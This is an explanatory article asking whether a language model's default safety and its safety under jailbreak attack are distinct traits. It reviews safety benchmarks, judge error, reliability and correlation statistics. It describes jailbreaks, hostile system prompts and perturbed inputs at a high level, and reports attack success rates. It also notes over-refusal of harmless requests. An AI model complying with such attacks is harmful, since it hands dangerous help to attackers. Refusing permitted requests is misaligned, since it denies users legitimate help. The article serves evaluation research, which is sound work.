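# Whether a language model's safety by default and its safety under attack are separate traits

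## What is compared: safety by default and safety under attack

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse requests for help with serious harm. To check whether the training worked, they and outside researchers use safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test requests with rules for scoring the answers. Most benchmarks summarize a model's answers as one percentage.

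That percentage depends heavily on how the tester phrases the request. A model can refuse nearly every harmful request that is stated plainly and still comply when someone disguises the same request or slips hostile instructions into the text that sets the model up. Researchers therefore often measure safety twice, once by default and once under attack, but they disagree about what the second measurement adds. It may measure a different property of the model, the same property under a harder test, a collection of unrelated weaknesses, or mostly something other than safety. The answer determines whether one number can represent a model's safety.

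### From requests to a percentage

The tester sends the model a list of harmful requests and collects one or more responses to each. A judge, usually another language model, marks each response safe or unsafe. The safety score is the percentage of responses marked safe.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes one such procedure. MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, used 264 requests, 24 for each of eleven kinds of harm. A group of language models scores each response from 0 to 2 on two scales: how far it treats the harmful act as acceptable, and how far it helps someone carry out the act. For most kinds of harm, a 2 on either scale makes the response unsafe, so a response that condemns the act can still fail if it contains usable instructions.

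A model's safety score depends partly on which requests are used to test it. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) reviewed 160 "harmful" prompts from an earlier jailbreak study and found that some asked for things like tips on using adult dating apps. A model that answers such a question loses points even though there is nothing wrong with answering it.

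The number of responses drawn per prompt also affects the score. Language models answer with some randomness, so a model may refuse a request on one try and comply on the next. If a model has a 1% chance of complying each time, 392 tries will produce at least one unsafe response about 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues drew 50 responses to each of those 160 prompts from Llama 2 7B Chat, an older model from Meta, at a setting that makes output more random. They counted a prompt as a failure if any response was unsafe, and 83% failed. The original study had reported 31%, from one response each. The requests were unaltered, so even a score "by default" means little unless the tester reports the number of responses per prompt.

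### Three kinds of pressure

Suppose a developer has trained a model never to give away the ending of a detective novel. If a user asks outright who the murderer is, the model refuses.

A *jailbreak* is an input designed to get a response the model would normally refuse to give. Here the user might ask for a bedtime story in which a retired policeman recounts the last chapter.

An *adversarial system prompt* puts the attack in the system prompt, the part of the input that sets a model's role and rules. The company running a service normally writes this part. A hostile version might tell the model that it works for a spoiler website and must reveal every ending. The user's question can still be ordinary. *DecodingTrust* (2023), an early trust benchmark for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, included a test of this kind. With hostile system prompts, both models produced toxic text with an average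 probability near 100%, even when the task itself was harmless.

A *perturbed input* changes the wording, spelling, style or language of a request but keeps its meaning, as in "whoo was the murdrer" or the same question in Swahili. People often produce perturbed inputs by accident, when they mistype. These changes don't always make a model less safe. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 61 model configurations in ten languages and found 22 that were more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training data.

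The three categories overlap, and MLCommons classifies some perturbations as jailbreaks. Chouldechova and colleagues use a simpler framework, in which an attack either transforms the request or changes the settings around it. Sending the request unchanged is the case where the transformation does nothing. The same procedure can therefore produce both the default score and the score under attack, with the attack as the only difference.

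### The scores and the gap

The *default safety score* is the share of plainly worded harmful requests to which a model gives a safe response, with no attempt to get round its safeguards. The *under-attack safety score* is the same share when the tester has altered the requests or set up the context so as to defeat those safeguards. Two further measures follow by subtraction:

attack success rate = 100% − under-attack safety score

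resilience gap = default safety score − under-attack safety score

MLCommons uses the second formula. In its illustration, a model that is safe 80% of the time normally and 60% of the time under attack has a resilience gap of 20 percentage points. The same judge scores both conditions, so the gap cannot come from a change of judge. The gap can be negative, as it was for three of the eight models Maple and colleagues tested.

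A small gap between a model's default safety score and its score under attack can be mistaken for safety. A model that falls from 50 to 45 has a much smaller gap than one that falls from 98 to 78, but it is far less safe in both conditions.

### How far scores fall, and whether models keep their order

People tend to confuse how many points models lose under attack with whether the models that were safest by default are still the safest under attack. An invented example shows the difference, using two panels of four models with the same set of default scores in each panel.

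| Model | Default | Under attack, first panel | Under attack, second panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98 | 78 | 62 |
| B | 95 | 75 | 78 |
| C | 90 | 70 | 65 |
| D | 85 | 65 | 83 |
| Average | 92 | 72 | 72 |

Scores fall by 20 points on average in both panels. In the first, every model loses exactly 20, so the correlation between default and under-attack scores is 1. In the second, A loses 36 points and D loses 2. The default scores there differ from their average by +6, +3, −2 and −7, and the under-attack scores differ from theirs by −10, +6, −7 and +11. The products of these pairs sum to −105, and dividing by √(98 × 306) to account for the spread of each set gives a correlation of about −0.61. Choosing model A for its default score would have worked well in the first panel, but in the second A is the worst of the four under attack. The average resilience gap would not have revealed this,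 because it is the same in both panels.

Psychologists have met the same problem when following people over time. *Key insights from studies on the stability of personality disorders* distinguishes mean-level stability (whether a group's average stays the same) from rank-order stability (whether individuals keep their ranks relative to one another), and either can occur without the other.

Real scores show both patterns. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports that seven models' safety scores fell by 13.3 to 59.4 points under jailbreaks, but their order changed little. The leader slipped to third and the bottom two swapped places. The top four had scored within a point of each other by default, so their original order carried almost no information. In *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), by contrast, jailbreak tests brought a "substantial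 reshuffling of safety rankings".

### Traits, factors and loadings

A *trait* is a lasting property of a model that researchers infer from its behaviour on many test items, much as a teacher infers a pupil's arithmetical ability from many sums. A tendency to refuse harmful requests would be a trait in this sense, if it exists. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, apply a strict standard to benchmarks, under which a test measures an attribute only if the attribute is real and differences in it cause the differences in the answers. If either condition fails, the score is only a count of passes and failures.

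A *factor* is a statistical dimension that accounts for the correlations among several test scores. If pupils who do well in algebra also tend to do well in geometry and arithmetic, one factor may account for most of the pattern. A test's *loading* on a factor measures how strongly the two are related, and its sign gives the direction. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) describe a factor they call refusal strictness. Three benchmarks of harmful requests load on it with one sign. A benchmark that rewards models for answering harmless requests that look harmful loads with the opposite sign, because models that refuse more of the harmful requests also tend to refuse more of the harmless ones.

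After the computer finds the factor, the researchers name it. The factor is therefore evidence for a trait, but that evidence is only as good as the reasoning that connects the two.

### Four readings of the difference

Maple and colleagues hold that default safety and jailbreak robustness are "related but separate system properties". They reason that a default test measures whether a system produces harmful content, while an attack test measures how well its safeguards against that content work under pressure. Two models with the same default score can differ greatly in how easily an attacker gets past those safeguards, and a model with a worse default score can lose less under attack. *ForesightSafety Bench* distinguishes a "soft" defence, which relies on intercepting suspicious input at the surface, from a "hard" one, which stays consistent while the model composes its response. The Llama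 models looked robust to direct requests but failed at least several times as often under attack. The Claude models remained robust, and in some cases their attack success rate went down. If this account is right, a developer could improve one property without changing the other. However, the mechanism is inferred from the scores, and different defences are only one possible cause of such a difference.

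Others see one trait met by harder items. Stewart and colleagues state the choice neatly: when models do well on some items and badly on others, the items may measure different things, or the same thing at different levels of difficulty. Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, makes the second option exact. In its simplest form,

P(safe response) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

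where θ is the model's level of the trait and b is the difficulty of the request. Take two models at θ = 3 and θ = 2. On a request with b = 0 they respond safely 95% and 88% of the time. If an attack adds 2 to the difficulty, the figures become 73% and 50%. The models have lost 22 and 38 points, their order is unchanged, and nothing about either of them is different except the question it faced. Unequal gaps are thus just what a single trait would produce. A reversal like the one in the second panel is much harder to explain this way, because a model with more of the trait should still do better on any item, however hard.

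The strongest support for this view comes from Zhang and colleagues, who found safety to be "primarily unidimensional", meaning that models that refuse one kind of harm generally refuse the others. Unlike the simple equation above, theirs includes a separate adjustment for each model in each language, so the same change of input can reduce safety more in some models than in others. They varied language and kind of harm, so applying the result to role-play or hostile system prompts is an extrapolation.

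On a more fragmented view, models have no general robustness, only vulnerabilities to particular attacks. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) calls robustness "highly attack-dependent" and warns that a single score can hide large pockets of vulnerability. In its clearest case, 15 of 30 attacks never succeeded against GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, but one succeeded 82% of the time. Which attacks work may even be partly accidental. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) trained small models on the same data with the same safety training and varied only the random seeds. When two models shared their pretraining run, the long first stage of training, their rates of non-refusal across jailbreak prompts correlated at 0.984. With separate pretraining runs on the same data, the correlation fell to 0.811, and the most effective attack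 template was the same in only 27% of pairs.

However, Chang and colleagues distinguish which prompts break a model from how often it breaks, and they found that how often depended strongly on the training data. The number of prompts that break a model might be fairly predictable even if the specific prompts are not, so a general trait could still exist.

On the most deflationary reading, the difference is a by-product of general capability or of how the judge marks responses. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on "safetywashing", in which apparent progress on safety was entangled with general progress. Greater capability can raise or lower safety scores. In *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025), models gave unsafe responses less often in languages where their general accuracy was higher (a rank correlation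 of −0.70). But as Maple and colleagues point out, a model too weak to decode a disguised request will reply harmlessly for reasons unrelated to safety. A more capable model may understand the request and comply. Capability is unlikely to be the full explanation. After adjusting for scores on two knowledge tests, Wang and colleagues still found a correlation of 0.72 across 19 models between avoiding harmful tasks as an agent and staying safe under jailbreaks, though the interval was wide (0.17 to 0.97).

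The case against the judges is harder to dismiss. An imperfect judge misses some unsafe responses and flags some safe ones, so that

measured unsafe rate = (share of unsafe responses caught × true unsafe rate) + (share of safe responses flagged × true safe rate)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that are both truly unsafe half the time. The judge is 80% accurate on each, but it makes different kinds of mistakes on them, so the measured unsafe rates are 60% and 46%. Responses to attacks are especially hard to judge because they may be written in code or as part of a story. Compared with human labels, the MLCommons judge marked 16.4% of unsafe responses as safe and 37.9% of safe responses as unsafe. These error rates cannot hold across the whole benchmark, because the judge would then report an unsafe rate of at least 37.9%, and the average under attack was 18.65%.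 The judge's error rates must therefore vary with the material. If they differ between responses to plain prompts and responses to attacks, part of the resilience gap comes from the judge's errors.

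## What a weak correlation can and cannot show

If safety by default and safety under attack were one trait, models that do well on one test should do well on the other. Even then, the correlation between the two scores can be weak if the scores are noisy, one test is too easy, the panel of models is small or the judge makes mistakes, so a weak correlation alone does not prove that there are two traits. Readers can work out most of these effects with simple formulas and check whether they are large enough to explain a reported correlation.

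### Noisy scores

A model run twice on the same benchmark will rarely get exactly the same score. Classical test theory splits each observed score into a true score (the average over endless repetitions) and an error. The *reliability* of a test is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true differences between models. It ranges from 0, when the differences in scores are all noise, to 1, when they are all real.

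Noise weakens correlations by a predictable amount. If the errors on the two tests are unrelated to each other and to the true scores, they widen the spread of both sets of scores without making the two sets vary together any more than before. The correlation then shrinks:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of default score × reliability of under-attack score)

With a true correlation of 0.9 and reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.9, the observed correlation is 0.9 × √0.45, or about 0.60.

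A safety benchmark can easily have a reliability of 0.5. Suppose a test has 264 requests, the number MLCommons used, and the models' true rates of safe responses average 97%. If the responses are independent, chance alone gives each score a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 1.05 percentage points. If the models' true rates have a standard deviation of 1 point, the reliability is 1² / (1² + 1.05²), or about 0.48. Now suppose the same models average 75% under attack, with true rates that have a standard deviation of 10 points. Chance adds more noise, about 2.7 points, but the reliability rises to 0.93 because the models' true rates differ much more.

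Researchers can estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed one by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. In the example, 0.60 / 0.67 gives 0.9. This requires good estimates of the reliabilities, for instance from a second test with fresh requests. If researchers underestimate the reliabilities, the corrected correlation will be too high and can even exceed 1. A longer test is a safer remedy, but raising reliability from 0.5 to 0.9 takes nine times as many requests of the same kind, according to the Spearman–Brown formula, which relates reliability to test length.

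Errors can also raise a correlation. Attack tests often reuse the default test's requests and judge. If the judge scores one model's writing style too harshly, that model loses points on both tests, and the two traits look more closely related than they are. The formula above assumes that this does not happen.

### A test that is too easy

A ceiling effect is the loss of information when nearly all models score close to the maximum. To see how much it can hide, take the item response equation from the previous section and add a discrimination parameter, *a*, which sets how steeply the chance of a safe response rises with the trait:

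P(safe response) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Let *a* be 2. Give a plain request a difficulty *b* of −3 and an attacked request a difficulty of 0. Two models at different levels of the same trait then have these chances of responding safely:

| Trait level θ | Plain request | Attacked request |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.9% | 73.1% |
| −0.5 | 99.3% | 26.9% |
| Difference | 0.6 points | 46.2 points |

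On a benchmark of 264 plain requests, the better model would give 0.24 unsafe responses on average and the worse one 1.8. In about a quarter of runs, the two would tie or the worse model would score better by chance. With 264 attacked requests, the worse model would almost never score better. For models near θ = 0, one attacked request gives about as much statistical information as a hundred plain ones.

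A ceiling on scores lowers the correlation even when there is no noise. If five models differ on a single trait, θ, with values of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, their default scores might be 88.1, 98.2, 99.8, 99.97 and 99.995, and their under-attack scores 1.8, 11.9, 50, 88.1 and 98.2. The models rank in the same order on both tests, but the ordinary (Pearson) correlation is 0.72 because it measures how closely points follow a straight line, and these follow a curve.

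A rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models, would be 1. The ordinary correlation would also be 1 if the researcher first converted each score *p* to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), because in this model log-odds rise linearly with the trait. Neither method can recover differences the benchmark didn't record. If two models pass every plain request, their default scores are tied and their log-odds are infinite.

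Choosing only well-behaved models also lowers the correlation. Suppose the two scores correlate at 0.9 across every model on the market, and a researcher picks models by default score so that those scores vary only a quarter as much. If the relationship is linear, the correlation among the chosen models falls to about 0.46. A study of a few leading chatbots, all with extensive safety training, makes a similar selection.

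### Too few models

A correlation from a handful of models is also very uncertain. The usual method for putting an interval around it is Fisher's transformation:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with a standard error of 1 / √(n − 3)

where *n* is the number of models. An observed correlation of 0.3 gives z = 0.31. With eight models, as in the panel that Maple and colleagues tested, the standard error is 0.45. Going 1.96 standard errors either way and converting back gives a 95% interval from −0.51 to 0.83. This is compatible with almost any account of the two scores. With 39 models the interval runs from −0.02 to 0.56, and it takes 44 before a correlation of 0.3 excludes zero.

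The result from 39 models would still be informative, because its upper limit is 0.56. Dividing that by 0.67, to correct for reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.9, gives 0.84, so a true correlation of 0.9 would be hard to defend even after a generous allowance for noise. A weak correlation can therefore be evidence that two scores measure partly different things, provided that the panel is large, the reliabilities are known and the default scores are not bunched at the top.

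These intervals assume that the models are independent, but models from one developer share training data and safety methods, and some are versions of one another. In the extreme case, if the 39 models were three identically behaving versions from each of 13 developers, there would be only 13 independent observations, and the interval would widen to −0.30 to 0.73. If one developer's models do well on both tests and another's do badly on both, the overall correlation may also be strong even though the scores are unrelated within each developer's models.

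Judge errors can also change how models rank. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models with a rewording attack. Qwen3-8B had the highest attack success rate under a check for refusal phrases (100%, against 98% for Vicuna-7B), but a language model judge gave it a rate of 4% and Vicuna-7B 64%.

### Why the resilience gap is a poor index of a trait

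A researcher who wants to isolate robustness from ordinary safety might think of using the resilience gap, since it subtracts one score from the other. Unfortunately, the subtraction builds both scores into the result. Let D be the default score and A the under-attack score, and suppose that they are uncorrelated and have the same variance, s². Then:

- the covariance of D with the gap, D − A, is s²
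- the variance of the gap is s² + s² = 2s²
- the correlation of D with the gap is s² / (s × s√2) = 1/√2, or about 0.71

The two scores are unrelated, yet the gap between them correlates at 0.71 with one of them. This correlation follows from the arithmetic alone, because the gap is calculated from both scores, but a reader could mistake it for evidence that safer models are more fragile.

In practice the variances are seldom equal, which creates a different problem. Suppose default scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, under-attack scores have one of 10, and the two are still uncorrelated. The gap between them then correlates at only 0.10 with the default score but at −0.995 with the under-attack score. The gap is almost the same measure as the under-attack score with its sign reversed, so a study that reports both gives nearly the same information twice.

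The gap is also noisier than the scores that go into it, because it contains the errors of both. For two scores with equal variances,

reliability of the gap = (average reliability − observed r) / (1 − observed r)

If the default and under-attack safety scores had reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.9 and an observed correlation of 0.60, the gap between them would have a reliability of 0.25, meaning three quarters of the variation in the gap would be noise.

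Even without noise, a single trait underlying both scores can produce different resilience gaps, such as the 27 and 72 points for the two models in the table above. The gap therefore does not show whether a model's loss is unusual for its default score.

### Effective robustness

To find that out, a researcher can predict each model's under-attack score from its default score and compare the prediction with the actual score. The method comes from work on image classifiers, programs that label photographs. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) evaluated 204 classifiers built for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They compared accuracy on the usual test with accuracy on photographs that were altered or came from other sources.

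They illustrate the problem with two models. One model's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% on the new photographs, and the other's falls from 90% to 76%. The second is slightly more accurate on the new photographs, but it lost 14 points rather than 5. Ranking models by accuracy on the new photographs therefore mixes robustness with how well they classified images in the first place.

Taori and colleagues therefore fitted a line to 78 standard models that had no special training for robustness, after putting both accuracies on the log-odds scale. The line gives a baseline, β(x), which is the accuracy to expect on the new photographs from a model with accuracy *x* on the usual ones. They then defined

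effective robustness = accuracy on the new test − β(accuracy on the usual test)

A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero, however many points it loses. For safety, the default score replaces ordinary accuracy, and the under-attack score replaces accuracy on the new test. In the item response example, the attack subtracts 6 from a model's log-odds. A model with a default score of 99.3% has log-odds of 5, so the line predicts log-odds of −1 under attack, which is a score of 27%. If the model scored 40% under attack, its effective robustness would be +13 points. Both models in the table lie exactly on the line.

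For many image tests the line fits extremely well. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained and tested more than 3,000 models. Across 1,060 of them, a straight line accounted for 99.5% of the variance in accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, a remake of a well-known test of small images. They plotted accuracy on the probit scale, a close relative of log-odds, because the trends were much more precise there than on the raw percentages. Making a classifier larger, training it longer or giving it more data of the same kind moved it along the line but not above it. When the fit is this tight, even a small departure from the line is easy to detect.

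This linear relationship does not always hold. On images of tissue from several hospitals, Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at a new one. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) describes conditions under which the correlation turns negative, including when models memorise mislabelled data. Researchers would have to test language models to learn whether safety under jailbreaks tracks default safety, as accuracy on a remade photo test tracks accuracy on the original, or varies widely, as accuracy at a new hospital does. There is some reason to expect a weaker correlation for jailbreaks, because an attacker searches for inputs on which a particular model fails, and people collecting new photographs usually don't.

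A positive residual also doesn't guarantee a good model. Taori and colleagues looked at classifiers trained to withstand tiny deliberate changes to images. On a test that used neighbouring video frames, these classifiers averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness. But for ResNet50, a common design, such training lowered accuracy on that test by 8.5 points on average. A model can rise above the line by getting worse at the ordinary task. In the same way, a language model could have good effective robustness and still be unsafe under attack, so readers need to see the under-attack score as well as the residual.

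Taori and colleagues drew their baseline from models with no robustness training. A similar baseline is harder to find for language models, because nearly every chatbot has had some safety training and many developers train against known jailbreaks. The choice of baseline models will therefore affect which models appear robust.

### What separate traits would require

Effective robustness against one attack may reflect only a quirk of that attack. If robustness is a general trait, the same models should tend to show it under different attacks, and scores under those attacks should correlate more strongly with each other than with the default score. The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske set out this kind of requirement in 1959, arguing that a test should correlate with other tests of the same trait and much less with tests of different traits. If the models rank differently under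 role-play, hostile system prompts and misspellings, there is little reason to treat robustness as a general trait. The attacks must differ substantially for this comparison to be useful, because the models will rank similarly under two versions of one role-play template whether or not robustness is general.

The comparison also has to allow for noise. Suppose there is only one trait, the default score has a reliability of 0.5, and two attack tests each have a reliability of 0.9. The attack tests will correlate at 0.90 with each other but at only 0.67 with the default score. This gap comes entirely from the noisy default test, even though it looks like good evidence for a separate trait. Effective robustness does not fix this, because adjusting for a noisy default score removes only part of the trait, and the residuals from the two attack tests still correlate at 0.82. Correcting the original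 correlations for reliability brings them all to 1, as expected for a single trait.

If the traits are separate, a statistical model with two factors should also predict responses better than a model with one. The two-factor model will nearly always fit the data at hand better, simply because it has more parameters to adjust. To test prediction instead, researchers can hide some responses, fit both models to the rest and check which gives the hidden responses higher probabilities. Hiding all of a language model's responses to one attack is a harder test than hiding a few scattered ones, because the prediction then has to come from that model's behaviour on other inputs. Such prediction should be possible if robustness is a general trait.

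Even if a second factor improved prediction, researchers would still need to work out what it measures. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, fitted several statistical models to results from a public leaderboard of language models and compared how well they predicted tasks left out of the fitting. Kearns studied capabilities rather than safety, but found that the dominant factor in ordinary factor analysis appeared to reflect mainly the size of the language model. A factor labeled "robustness" could also reflect size or general capability, so researchers should include both in the statistical models they compare.

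The third requirement is an intervention that changes one score without changing the other. Correlations between models depend partly on how developers work. A careful developer may train a model both to refuse ordinary harmful requests and to resist jailbreaks, which would make the two scores rise together even if the traits are separate. A strong correlation therefore doesn't prove that there is a single trait, and deliberately changing one model gives better evidence about the cause.

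A ceiling on the default score can also make the effects of training misleading. If training raised a model from θ = −0.5 to θ = 0.5 in the earlier example, its default score would rise by 0.6 points and its under-attack score by 46. The developer would probably report that training improved robustness and left ordinary safety unchanged, even though the example has only one trait and training raised it. Harder plain requests would help because they leave the default score room to move. Stronger evidence for separate traits would be an intervention that raised one score and lowered the other, or one kind of training that changed only the default score and another that changed only the under-attack score. Any gain under attack should also extend to attacks that were not in the training, since the model may have learned to recognise only one pattern.

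Research on people at work offers a partial parallel. In 1988 Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli compared supermarket cashiers' performance over ordinary shifts (typical performance) with their performance in short sessions when they knew they were being watched (maximum performance). *The Federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)* (Cascio and Aguinis, 2001) reports that the two measures correlated "only slightly"; a later meta-analysis found a moderate correlation of 0.42. *Working Hard and Working Smart* (Klehe and Anderson, 2007) tested the proposed explanation, that observation makes nearly everyone try hard. In the study, 138 people looked up prices online for an hour and a half, under both typical and maximum conditions. Under maximum conditions, people tried harder, and their performance depended less on effort and more on knowledge and skill. That result supports the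 distinction better than a low correlation does, because it gives a reason for the two measures to differ. The parallel with language models is loose because an observed cashier does the same job with more effort, whereas an attack changes the model's input, and it is unclear what in a language model would correspond to effort.

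## Benchmarks that test the same requests with and without attack

The most direct evidence comes from benchmarks that give a model the same requests with and without an attack. *DecodingTrust*, an early example from 2023, ran some tests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with ordinary system prompts and then with hostile ones. It also tested perturbed inputs, though largely on tasks such as judging whether a sentence is positive or negative, where a failure is a wrong answer rather than a harmful one. GPT-4 was usually more trustworthy than GPT-3.5 on standard tests, but it was easier to mislead with jailbreaks or hostile system prompts, possibly because it followed instructions more precisely, including misleading ones.

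That reversal is hard to explain with a single trait, but a comparison of two models is limited evidence. If the scores were unrelated, the order would flip half the time. Later benchmarks tested many more models and don't support a general rule that the more advanced model is easier to mislead. In some comparisons, the newer or larger model's score fell much less under attack.

### Thirty-nine models, all less safe under attack

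MLCommons released a draft of its jailbreak benchmark, version 0.5, in October 2025. It took 1,200 requests from its existing safety test and sent them unchanged to each model to get a default score. Software then rewrote every request using each of a set of known attacks, so no model could score well just because it got easier combinations of request and attack.

*AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) tested 39 text models on the same requests with and without attack. All were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them, and the results are anonymous. The average safety score fell from 79.9% by default to 60.1% under attack, a resilience gap of 19.8 points. MLCommons noted in its summary that none of these models did as well under attack as by default. On a five-grade scale, 29 models dropped one grade, six dropped two and four kept their grade. Five other models,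 which accept images, averaged 83.3% by default and 58.0% under attack, although one of them did better under attack.

The direction of the change looks clear, but its size depends on the judge. Goel and colleagues compared five candidate judges on a small labelled set to which they had applied the attacks. One candidate missed 84.8% of unsafe responses and another flagged 75.9% of safe ones. The judge they chose missed 17.1% and wrongly flagged 29.7%. If those rates held for all the attacked responses, the true unsafe rate under attack can be worked out from the measured one:

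true unsafe rate = (39.9 − 29.7) / (82.9 − 29.7) ≈ 19%

That is less than half of the judge's figure. The same correction fails for the plain requests, where the measured unsafe rate (20.1%) was below the judge's rate of false alarms. The judge must have made fewer mistakes there, but nobody has published how many fewer. If it made none, the true unsafe rate by default was about 20%, and safety did not fall on average under attack. If it wrongly flagged a fifth of the safe responses, the true default rate was near zero and the fall was about 19 points. The truth is probably in between, and the case for a real fall rests partly on other benchmarks, with other judges, that also showed one.

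Goel and colleagues chose to grade safety and jailbreak resistance as "independent characteristics of an AI system". They had seen systems that were strong in one and not the other, but they kept the models anonymous and gave no table of scores, so outsiders can't calculate how closely the two are correlated. Most models dropped exactly one grade under attack. This is consistent with scores falling by roughly the same amount across models, but each grade covers a wide enough range that the models' ranking could still have changed considerably.

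They also propose a sign of independence in individual responses. Some requests that got a safe response when plain will get an unsafe one under attack, and others will change in the opposite direction. They argue that more changes in both directions suggest that default safety and resistance to attack are more independent. But randomness also produces such changes. If a model responds unsafely to each request 20% of the time and gets every request twice without an attack, on average 16% of the requests will go from safe to unsafe and another 16% from unsafe to safe. Changes in both directions are therefore evidence of independence only when they exceed what repeated plain requests produce.

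### Models that were safer under attack

Maple and colleagues describe version 1.0, which tested far fewer models but named them. Eight open-weight models each answered 264 plain requests and attacked versions of the same requests. The test used twelve attacks, but the results include only eleven because the judge could not handle the responses to the twelfth. The share of unsafe responses rose by an average of 7.57 percentage points, from 11.08% on plain requests to 18.65% under attack.

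Maple and colleagues warn against comparing this result with the 19.8 points of a year earlier to conclude that models had improved, since the models, the requests, the attacks and the judge had all changed. The results for violent crime show how much these changes matter. In version 0.5, the models responded unsafely to about 25% of plain requests in this category, one of the three worst rates. In version 1.0, the rate was 1.56%, the lowest of any category.

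The choice of requests alone could account for much of such a change. For version 1.0, MLCommons first tested about 12,000 requests on twelve models and kept only those that at least two models had answered unsafely. From these it shortlisted the 75 in each category that the most models had answered safely, and two people picked 24 of them. This selection usefully keeps default scores from being near-perfect, but it also means the 11% figure doesn't estimate how often these models respond unsafely to plain requests in general. If each chosen request had drawn unsafe answers from exactly two of the twelve screening models, those models would have had an average unsafe rate of 16.7% on the chosen requests.

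The average gap also differed by model size. The three models with no more than 31 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) had a mean gap of about 21 points, close to the previous year's result. If the overall average weights all eight models equally, the other five averaged about −0.5 points. Gemma 4 31B Instruct, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 had negative gaps, and GPT-OSS 120B lost only 3.3 points.

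Maple and colleagues offer several possible explanations for how an attack can make a model safer, and say that their data can't separate them. A model may fail to decode a disguised request and reply with something harmless. Or it may decode the request and comply in a form that the judge fails to decode. A model may also recognise the disguise itself. Developers can train a model to reject anything that looks like a jailbreak, and such a model would refuse a disguised request for a cake recipe as readily as one for a weapon. Its score under attack would be a poor measure of how it handles harmful requests. Sending harmless requests in the same disguises would help to show whether a model is recognising the disguise or the harm, and MLCommons is considering a similar test.

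Negative gaps could also come from sampling error or from the way requests were screened. Each default score rests on 264 responses, so a model that is unsafe 10% of the time has a margin of error of about 3.6 points either way, and a gap of −2 would be weak evidence of a real difference. An error-prone judge did the screening, which would have favoured requests whose harmless answers the judge tends to flag as unsafe. Those false alarms would recur in the default scores but could disappear under attack if the model refused outright.

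The difference between small and large models also calls for caution, because the attacks may suit small models better. MLCommons tried several configurations of each attack on three models and kept the ones that worked best. Two of the three were small (Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5-7B), and the third, DeepSeek-R1, was an older large model. Qwen2.5-7B was also one of the eight models tested, and Maple and colleagues acknowledge that its gap may be too large as a result.

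The judge's reliability is also uncertain. Nine people labelled the same 40 responses and agreed closely on which were unsafe (0.88 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement), but only one person labelled each of the remaining 819. Maple and colleagues grade models against a fixed reference model, which cancels errors that affect every model equally, but not errors that depend on a response's length or format, which attacks change.

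### Attacks flatten the differences between kinds of harm

Version 1.0 also gives scores for each kind of harm, averaged over the eight models. By default, the unsafe rate ran from 1.56% for violent crime to 20.31% for sexual content. Under attack, the range was narrower, from 14.78% for child sexual exploitation to 22.66% for intellectual property.

| Kind of harm | Unsafe by default | Unsafe under attack | Gap |
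|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crime | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% | 9.57 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 |
| Privacy | 17.71% | 20.60% | 2.89 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |

Maple and colleagues explain the pattern by saying that the harms models refuse most often have the most refusals for an attack to overcome. Across all eleven kinds of harm, the gap has a correlation of −0.91 with the default unsafe rate. That isn't strong evidence for their explanation, because the gap is calculated from the default rate, and two unrelated sets of rates with these spreads would give −0.93. The correlation between the default and under-attack rates is more informative. It is 0.50 in version 1.0 and 0.86 in version 0.5. Both figures compare kinds of harm, so they don't show whether the safest models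 stay safest under attack.

The flattening itself is probably real, since *ForesightSafety Bench* found something similar with different models, attacks and requests. Averaged over 18 models, its unsafe rate rose under attack from 0.4% to 12.2% for physical and psychological harm, but only from 4.0% to 6.2% for sexual content and the protection of minors.

One plausible reason is that developers agree about violence but disagree about sex and personal data. A model whose developer allows erotic fiction will lose points on a default test, however strong its safeguards are. The default score then reflects both what the developer allows and how reliably the model follows those rules, while a score under attack would depend more on that reliability.

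### A panel that kept its order

The best evidence that models keep the same safety ranking under attack comes from *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*. It scores eight small models with and without attack on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions. The attacks are six jailbreaks, each applied to every instruction.

| Model | Default | Under attack |
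|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 100.0 | 79.0 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 99.8 | 86.5 |
| Pangu-Embedded-7B | 99.8 | 84.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.0 | 75.6 |
| Qwen3-8B-Think | 97.3 | 52.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 94.8 | 35.4 |
| Pangu-Embedded-7B-Think | 75.0 | 42.1 |
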